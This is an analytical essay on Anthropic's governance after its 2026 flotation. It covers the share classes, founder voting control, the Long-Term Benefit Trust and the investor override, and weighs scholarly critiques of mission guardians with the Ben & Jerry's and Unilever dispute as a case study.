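When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it kept the trust and added a second centre of power. The cover of the October draft of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
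| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

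Class N shares give suppliers a financial stake in the company without a say in running it. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the flotation and Google 13.4%, but neither can use those shares to vote for a director. Seven companies in the chip and computing business also bought $26 billion of Class N shares privately at the time of the flotation. If one of these companies sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. Suppliers may still have influence through rights in their contracts, although Zinner points out that having those rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to press Anthropic.

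Unlike the ten-vote shares that many technology founders hold, Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues. Seven founders own it through a limited liability company: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder.

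Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. New investors bought shares even though they could read in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Blair and Stout would say that investors give up control in return for something, such as the commitment of people who would otherwise hold back.

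The purchase is weak evidence for that view, because founders with extra votes are now common and have not put investors off. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may simply have wanted shares in a fast-growing company and accepted the terms on offer.

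### Who elects the seven directors

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. Because the founders' share carries more than half of that vote, four founders who agree can decide all three elections, whatever the public wants. Before the flotation, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with preferred shares had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic had created an investors' seat in 2023 to give investors a direct voice on the board, but they no longer have a seat outside the founders' control.

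The trust elects the other four directors. Its appointees first became a majority in 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three whom it had not. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so for at least five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the chief executive without winning over one of the others. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

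One of the trust's four seats comes with a further condition. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch's reading of the October draft, the process has three steps:

1. The trust nominates a person for this "designated" seat, or decides to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision.
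3. If it refuses, it can put the question to a vote of the employees.

Zinner confirms that the final prospectus kept an additional approval requirement for one of the four seats. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". This exemption allows Amodei, a founder, to help review the trust's choice.

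Under these rules, the trust can fill three seats on its own, and the founders can fill three if they agree. The remaining director needs the trust's nomination and the acceptance of either the committee or the staff. The board therefore looks more like three against three, with one director in between, than four against three. This resembles the start-up boards that Blair described, which had a tie-breaker acceptable to both sides, except that at Anthropic the trustees have taken the investors' place.

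Mowshowitz concluded from the October draft that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On the reported terms, the employees can block the trust's candidate or keep a director the trust wants to remove, but they apparently cannot install someone the trust never nominated. Blocking can still be enough, because an empty seat leaves the board tied, and a director who survives an attempted removal may feel more loyal to the staff than to the trust.

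### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders' 50.1% is voted as a block only while most of them agree. If they cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour one candidate for the board, three favour another and one abstains. If Class A holders split 60 to 40, so do the founders' votes, and the public shareholders' favourite wins. Public shareholders thus gain power when the founders are deadlocked, which may encourage the founders to settle their differences in private.

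Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the company goes public. Class A holders would then fill the three general seats. They could not replace the whole board at one meeting, because the directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. Companies once widely used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers.

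The trust has no such expiry date. After the founders' share lapses, it would still elect four directors, and no single group would likely control the other three. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That may overstate the trustees' role. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would therefore have to act through the directors they chose.

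### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charitable organisation Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Under the final prospectus they do so by majority vote, after giving notice to the board committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. Trustees can serve any number of one-year terms.

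Only Shah, who chairs the trust, was still a member in October 2026. The other members were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer listed as a member. Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

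After this turnover, most of the current trustees were chosen by other trustees and not by Anthropic's board, which weakens the objection that the founders picked their own supervisors. But four of the first five trustees left within about three years, and trustees who serve so briefly may struggle to keep up with the executives they are supposed to watch. The mix of expertise has changed too, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. This is a weaker complaint against a mediating board, which mainly needs good judgment and the confidence of the parties, than against a body whose job is to recognise a dangerous model.

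### What investors can override

An investor override lets a large majority of investors remove or disempower a company's mission guardians. Critics call Anthropic's version a kill switch, while the company calls it a failsafe. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues explain that the required majority would grow as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful. Neither account includes the required percentages.

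That left outsiders guessing for three years. Even in October 2026, loops found no override in the company's charter, which allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. It inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Outsiders could not tell whether investors needed two-thirds of the votes or nine-tenths, or which shares counted, so they could not judge how secure the trustees were. The directors the trustees elected could not judge this either, unless they had seen the agreement.

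According to 凤凰网's account of the October draft, once the founders' control has ended, the trust will continue until holders of 85% of the ordinary shares vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board agrees. The account is less clear about whether the same vote could end the trust while the founders' share still exists.

Anthropic's ownership makes the already high threshold of 85% even harder to reach. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If only Class A shares count, the founders hold about a seventh of the vote, because Amazon, Google and a charitable fund set up by Anthropic hold at least a third of the company in Class N shares. Any group with slightly more than 15% can block an override, so the founders would need very few allies. If Class N shares count as well, Amazon alone has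 almost enough votes to block one. Investors could probably use the override only against trustees who had alienated almost everyone, including the founders. The founders' position will weaken as they give their shares away, unless the recipients vote with them.

Such a high threshold is a strength if the greater danger is pressure from investors. A lower one would make the trustees answer to investors, which would give the directors reason to put the share price first. But the high threshold also leaves less protection against trustees who do harm, the danger that Fried and Reiter stress in a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on.

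### How closely the structure fits the theory

A mediating board needs a surplus to divide, and Anthropic has one for now. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September, and the company also has to pay its staff. Proceeds from the flotation can cover the gap, and continued growth would close it. If growth stalled for long, the board would have to divide losses, and suppliers would be paid before the other contributors because of their contracts.

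The theory also requires the contributors to stay and accept the board's rulings. Market Basket's workers had no formal voice and had to shut down the business to be heard, and OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employee vote gives staff a lawful way to resist, at least over one director. But the nominating committee decides whether to refer the matter to them, and nothing in the reported terms allows them to start a vote themselves. They also have no vote on pay, safety policy or the release of a model, which are more likely reasons for a walkout.

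Suppliers have committed more money than the employees but have no general vote, which is consistent with Blair and Stout's objection to separate elections for each group. They required that no contributor control the board. The trust meets this condition for three directors and partly for a fourth. The trust's members have no money in Anthropic, do not work there, and now choose one another.

The founders are contributors, however, and they have much more power than a mediating board would allow. They serve as chief executive and president and can fill three board seats. If most of them agree, they can also decide any question that goes to the general vote. A merger generally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the founders can veto one even if every director and every public shareholder supports it. Unless the charter requires a larger majority, the founders and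 the board could also end Anthropic's status as a PBC without any other shareholder's support.

The founders cannot bind the board in the same way. The investors chose Razavi as a director, and she may not always side with the founders, although she now depends on their vote to keep her seat. If she sided with them, all four directors elected by the trust would have to agree to overrule the founders' side, even on the release of a dangerous model. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that such a decision must go to the board, and the board's safety committee currently consists of two directors, Narasimhan and Liddell. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors can take up the question whenever they wish. Until they do, the management team, which the founders lead, makes the decision.

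## The view that money will prevail over the mission

A board that investors do not control may still do what investors want. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this the standard critique of mission guardians. On this view, the guardians will give way because the company needs investors' money, its partners' technology, and the goodwill of its founders and of employees who own shares. The view's main proponents care about the public, but they doubt that a new way of choosing directors removes enough of the pressure on those directors.

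### Who appoints and pays the directors

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that, in ordinary companies, a rule letting directors weigh the interests of people other than shareholders only gives them discretion, so its effect depends on how they want to use it. Shareholders elect the directors, and almost all S&P 500 companies give them substantial share awards, which make up more than half of their total pay.

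Bebchuk and Tallarita examined twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable when it endorsed stakeholder governance in 2019. Outside directors received on average about $183,000 a year in shares and $136,000 in cash. None of the companies mentioned stakeholders' interests when explaining how it set this pay. Ten of the twenty revised their governance guidelines in the year after the endorsement, but only S&P Global changed what it said about the company's purpose. It presented attention to stakeholders as a way to advance shareholders' interests.

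Sales of companies provide a better test, because many American states let directors consider employees and communities when someone offers to buy the business. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) report that corporate leaders in these states bargained for shareholders and for themselves but did little to protect anyone else. A public benefit corporation (PBC) goes further by requiring its directors to weigh other interests. But the directors decide how much each interest counts, so the finding is a bad sign for any PBC whose shareholders choose the board.

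Blair and Stout would answer that social norms can make directors trustworthy. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that if norms were enough, companies would not need to give executives large share awards to make them serve shareholders.

This argument applies to an AI company only if the people who elect its directors want profit or the directors' pay depends on the share price. Anthropic's trust removes the first condition for the directors it elects. It does not by itself remove the second, because a director the trustees elect still gains from a higher share price if the company pays her in shares. Fried and Reiter point out that a company also cannot easily pay directors for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended.

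### Hiring the people instead of buying the company

Roberto Tallarita applied the argument to OpenAI in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), soon after the company's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tallarita thought Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and key colleagues amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. OpenAI's governing documents bound the company but could not stop its people from taking their knowledge to an employer that did not share its mission.

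This works only if the knowledge is portable and the new employer can use it quickly. Microsoft was unusually well placed because it already supplied OpenAI's computing power. A smaller rival could hire the same researchers and still lack the machines to continue their work.

Tallarita also expected competition for capital to weaken any commitment. Even if lawyers could write a perfect ban on putting profit first, investors would prefer a company that left the matter vague. The people who designed OpenAI's structure had little reason to write a ban without loopholes while they were raising large sums. Tallarita still wanted companies to experiment, such as by appointing directors with more varied views and rewarding them for spending time on the job and debating decisions. But he concluded that governments would have to control the most serious risks, as they do with nuclear weapons. Corporate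 law deals with surprises by giving somebody the right to decide what happens to the company's assets, and that right is little use if nobody can switch the AI system off.

### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term amoral drift for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. This can happen even when shareholders are not selfish. Suppose a woman owns 100 shares, worth $100 each, in a company that avoids a polluting process. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110 a share. She would give up the $1,000 gain if that alone would prevent the pollution. But if her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is very unlikely to prevent it, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way and the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting process themselves to keep control. Some will do so even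 without a bidder, because they believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

The AI companies of 2023 were private, so they had no dispersed shareholders whom money could tempt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that they would drift from their missions anyway, under pressure from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who have a large stake in the company's future profits and provide something essential to it. An employee on a plain salary tends to prefer caution because she could lose her job if a gamble fails, but owning shares gives her a reason to gamble. When OpenAI's staff sold some of their shares in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

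Start-ups have little cash, so they pay for scarce talent and computing power with shares. This creates superstakeholders, shareholders who, unlike a typical investor, can bring the company to a halt. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Employees can cause drift in this way only if they expect a decision to reduce the value of their shares, care more about that than about the mission, and can leave together for an employer who wants them. Even the employee revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 does not show what motivated the employees, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of those events is speculative. At Anthropic, some staff joined for the safety work and might threaten to leave if the board abandoned it.

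The article rates both companies' structures poorly. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its mission, and that nonprofit control made matters worse because the directors were too far from the business to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react. It adds that becoming a PBC would probably not have helped. It leaves open whether Anthropic will drift, but finds that its defences, too, protect mainly against pressure from shareholders. It also criticises relying on shareholders to enforce the trust's terms, since they are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable. The article concludes that drift may be inevitable, though one crisis at one company is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

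One remedy is to award employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another is to issue low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The company could then pay staff in cash instead of shares, if enough lenders cared about the mission to accept a low return.

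### Pressure without votes

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) argues that even ideal guardians would sometimes give in to investors. Venture capital investors usually supply money in stages, and a start-up running out of cash may have to accept their terms. If they refuse to keep funding it, other investors will suspect that something is wrong.

Weiss illustrates this with a guardian who cares only about the product's net value to society. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product less profitable. The investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. Weiss assigns closure a value of zero.

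| Value without the feature | Value with it | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

The guardian gives in only in the last case, where the product does more good than harm even without the feature. Only a zealot who wanted to minimise risk above all else would refuse, and Weiss thinks such a person would make worse decisions overall. The result is less reassuring if a careless rival would take over the company's customers when it closed. Closing would then do net harm, so the guardian might release a product that also did some net harm.

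The threat also has to be believable. An investor that closes the company loses its own stake, and a company with other sources of money can ignore the threat. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes founders of sought-after AI companies negotiating away investors' usual protections. Some investors can veto a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. This evidence concerns contract terms rather than refusals to fund, but it suggests that staged funding gives investors less power over the most sought-after companies than over a typical start-up.

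Large technology companies can apply similar pressure by withholding computing power or data. They may want early access to a model or more business for their data centres more than a return on their shares, which is why Weiss doubts that OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits would have restrained them. This pressure works only if the AI company cannot switch suppliers in time and its contracts leave the supplier free to withhold them.

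An irreplaceable founder may have as much power as either. Investors often back a start-up because of its founders, and could be left with what Weiss calls an "empty shell" if the founders left. But a founder's threat to leave favours profit only if the founder wants to move faster than the guardians do. A founder who cared more about safety could use the same threat to slow a release.

Weiss also questions whether guardians would make better decisions than founders even if nobody pressured them. Guardians have less to gain from an unsafe product, but founders who have spent years on a technology usually understand it better. When a danger is technically hard to detect, a founder with money at stake could be the better judge. In a shorter summary of the argument, Weiss suggests that these structures may do more to advertise a commitment to safety than to enforce it.

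### Directors with little to bargain with

Levine-Schnur and Ofir argue in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025) that companies like OpenAI combine the weaknesses of a business and a charity. They give their reasons in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The nonprofit side lacks transparent governance and an enforceable mission, while the commercial side faces no threat of hostile takeover and has no clear duty to investors. Directors appointed for the public interest have few staff, no shareholders supporting them and no funding they can withhold. People closer to investors run the operations and allocate resources.

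This makes the directors powerless only if their legal authority is not enough to get things done. That is plausible when they want something built, such as a large safety programme, because they need managers to put effort into it. Refusing to approve a release takes less cooperation, although the managers still have to obey. The argument also supports the claim that guardians are weak more than the claim that profit wins, because if neither the nonprofit nor the investors can restrain the managers, the outcome depends on what the managers want.

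### How far the replies go

OpenAI told investors about its nonprofit mission in its contracts, and its website advised them to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic warned public investors in its prospectus that they would have little influence. Investors accepted these terms knowingly, so they can hardly claim that a costly delay for safety betrays them. But they can still refuse to provide more money, and they may have invested believing that the board would seldom sacrifice much profit. If so, the first expensive decision could lower the share price and anger employees who own shares.

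Founders' votes offer protection against the original kind of amoral drift. Hart and Zingales list shares with unequal votes among the defences open to a founder with a social mission. With 50.1% of the general vote, Anthropic's founders can defeat a hostile bidder as long as most of them agree, so the board does not need to chase profit to keep one away. This protection depends on the founders' own motives. At the flotation price, each of the seven held shares worth about $20 billion. Even after giving away the 80% they have pledged, each would keep about $4 billion. The pledged shares also give them an interest in a high share price, since a higher price means more money for the causes they support.

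Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they cannot use those shares to remove a director who delays a model. They and other suppliers still have leverage through their contracts, because Anthropic has committed to spend slightly more in the year after September 2026 than its current annual rate of revenue. Its existing products would keep earning money during a delay, but it made these commitments expecting rapid growth, so the board would face financial pressure to release the model even if no supplier asked it to.

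For now Anthropic can resist that pressure. Its earlier funds and flotation proceeds total more than $200 billion, enough to cover about three years of commitments at the current rate if it had no other costs. The pressure will grow if sales slow as larger bills come due. Suppliers would then have more power to demand changes in return for easier terms, though they would also lose if Anthropic failed. Their demands would not always favour speed, because Google, which is also a competitor, could gain from a delay.

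## The view that guardians who answer to nobody do harm

Some critics think mission guardians will be too weak to stop financial interests from prevailing. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians strong enough to defy investors can both harm those investors and defeat their own mission. They call this outcome "double trouble" and name the risk of it after Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker where they think it first happened.

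### Agents without principals

Shareholders can replace an ordinary director if they dislike what she does, but nobody outside the board can replace guardians who choose its new members themselves. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals". Guardians may have legal duties, but at the companies in question these duties leave them free to put the mission before profit. Bonuses can't guide them either, because their goal is so open-ended. Little except her own judgment can stop a guardian who is about to make an expensive mistake.

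According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is meant to make directors accountable for how they balance profit against the public benefit. But the trustees answer mainly to one another, so the objection to unaccountable guardians applies to them too.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who can override them to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI fully insulated, because investors had no lawful way to get rid of them, and Anthropic's partly insulated, because a large enough majority of investors can end the trust.

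### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept voting control after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and accepted an unusual division of power to secure the deal.

Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, but it filled only two of the eleven board seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of these directors could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could block any licence or other use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. The governing documents listed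 eleven priorities for the mission, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as progressive but "nonpartisan".

Each side could therefore frustrate the other. The independent directors could refuse to license the brand, but they could not give orders to the staff, who all reported to Unilever's chief executive.

For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped it. Ben & Jerry's also brought out flavours in support of progressive causes. Relations were often tense, and at times the directors considered suing.

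### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory extended beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to end sales there. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, focused increasingly on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. An amended licence that October covered only "the State of Israel", but Zinger kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location.

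On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the independent directors' wishes, and the directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

People disagree even about what to call this decision. The company announced that it would stop selling ice cream in occupied Palestinian territory. Fried and Reiter call this a boycott of Israel, because under Israeli law the company could stop selling in the territories only if it stopped selling in Israel too.

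### What the decision cost Unilever

Most of the backlash fell on Unilever, the parent company. Zinger sued in the United States, plaintiffs in Israel filed two class actions, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Unilever's shareholders also brought a class action, which an American court dismissed. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares.

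The total loss is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ice cream dispute. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news story that Fried and Reiter cite for the loss links a 6% fall in the shares to rising commodity prices. Unilever was worth about $150 billion before the fall, so a 6% drop is about $9 billion, nearly all of the loss that Fried and Reiter report.

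The departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, is also hard to attribute to the board of Ben & Jerry's. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, had urged Jope to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. But Unilever's investors had several reasons to be unhappy in those years. The Reuters headline that the paper cites for Jope's exit mentions both Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug company's consumer health business.

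Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried gave expert evidence in a private arbitration arising from one of these disputes, but they do not say for which side. The paper draws on court filings from both sides, and the main events are not in doubt. The disclosure therefore matters less for the facts than for judgments of blame, such as the claim that taking a position on the conflict fell outside the company's historical mission.

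### How the directors lost

In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence was due to expire, Unilever settled with him by giving him the business in Israel and the territories outright. He received the rights to the Hebrew trademarks and could register Arabic ones, but he did not get the English ones. As the owner, he could sell the ice cream for as long as he liked.

The board sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond collective. Unilever rejected Mittal's choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found that it had reasonably refused the first ones. That November the board sued again over these promises and also complained that Unilever had blocked the board's public statements. In June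 2025 Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity it had given about $5 million a year, and accused the foundation's trustees of resisting an audit.

Unilever had announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent in December 2025 and quickly imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

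The former directors challenged these changes, but a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth in August, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments.

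Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum has accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned in July that the loss of funding threatened its operations, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to paying, according to Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

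A new owner pushed the directors out within weeks, which makes it harder to say that they answered to nobody. Fried and Reiter anticipated this objection, replying that the legality of the removals was in dispute and that for more than four years everyone involved, including Unilever, had acted as if the directors were untouchable.

### Too much power, or too little?

Harm to investors does not by itself prove that guardians have failed. Unilever had agreed that the directors could sometimes put values before profit, and guardians who never cost investors anything would be of little use. Fried and Reiter accept that if the guardians had hurt investors but advanced the mission, one could say the arrangement worked as intended. Their case therefore depends on showing that the mission also suffered.

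The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted the ice cream out of the territories, but sales there became permanent because Unilever still had the power to give the business to Zinger. If these guardians had controlled the company completely, they could have let the licence lapse and achieved their aim at investors' expense. An investor override would have protected Unilever but would not have helped the directors' cause.

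*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 article in the Washington University Law Review, had already drawn the opposite lesson from the same company. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to an unchecked parent company with other motives. It proposes giving the parent obligations towards the subsidiary similar to fiduciary duties. No scholar seems to have published a direct reply to Fried and Reiter by late 2026, so this article remains the clearest statement of the other side.

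How to judge the outcome also depends on what the mission was. If Fried and Reiter are right that it did not cover the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, then the directors defeated a goal of their own rather than the one Unilever had promised to protect. The paper allows for this by judging the directors against the mission "as they saw it". Cohen has a broader view of what the company stands for. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, quotes him asking whether it will keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

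Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors made their mistake either because they misjudged the limits of their power or because they cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Directors who misjudge their power need better advice and a clearer contract, but if directors mainly want to take a stand, somebody may need the power to remove them.

Divided control cannot explain the paper's other example, OpenAI, because its nonprofit directors had full legal authority when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They reinstated him within days. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe as a result, but this is much harder to establish than the ownership of the ice cream business.

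### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed bodies also control some successful companies with public shareholders. Fried and Reiter examine two of them, the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and argue that neither should reassure investors in OpenAI, because at both the controlling body needs the company to make money.

| Company | Controlling body | Purpose of that body | Does the purpose depend on profit? |
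|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | To support a school and its students | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | To give the business a stable base and pay for research and other good causes | Yes |
| OpenAI | A foundation that owns about 26% | To ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity | Only partly |
| Anthropic | A trust with no claim on profits | To balance the mission with the interests of investors and others | No |

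Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can give the company a stable base just by keeping control of it, which deters takeovers. The foundation's other purposes, such as medical research, require money from the company far into the future.

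A safety mission can require a company to give up profitable products. The OpenAI Foundation has some financial reason to want profit, since it can spend its share of the gains on causes its directors favour. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this may make the directors less willing to sacrifice income. Anthropic's trustees have no such incentive, although their instructions require them to consider investors' interests.

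The distinction is sensible, but it removes most of the long-lived examples from the comparison. The paper also excludes Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have missions but no outside investors to conflict with. That leaves two companies with fully insulated guardians, and both had a crisis.

### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always do harm, and they note that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for twenty years. They argue that, although the sample is small, investors would be unwise to ignore two public breakdowns in two attempts. The warning is fair, but two cases do not show how often such boards fail. If each board had only a 30% chance of ever breaking down, both would still do so about one time in eleven.

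The paper also does not compare guardians with ordinary boards. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under normal directors, appointed by people with money at stake. But directors who answer to investors can also misjudge how employees will react. At Market Basket, directors elected by the shareholders set off a costly revolt by dismissing the chief executive.

A decision about a dangerous model differs in other ways from a dispute over where to sell ice cream. It concerns the product itself, and the directors can order more tests before they commit. It is also often easier to reverse. If the tests find nothing, the company releases the model a few months late, whereas Ben & Jerry's could not take back its announcement without another political fight. And guardians who do too little could cause far more harm in AI.

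Fried and Reiter recognise that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream cannot, and they say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. They compare governance structures, and in one respect those of the AI companies look worse. Ben & Jerry's directors had a written list of priorities and still took up a cause that was not on it. A duty to benefit all of humanity limits a determined board even less.

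This problem could get worse over time. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its board before the sale, and nobody in 2000 would have predicted what their successors did. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon, but they expect the risk to grow as new people join and as politics and technology change.

### What an investor override changes

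An override works mainly as a threat, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that nearly all investors would strongly oppose. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the override when humanity is really in danger, or at least to hesitate for fear of public criticism or government action. Investors would be most likely to use it when guardians behaved unreasonably, which would give guardians a reason to act reasonably.

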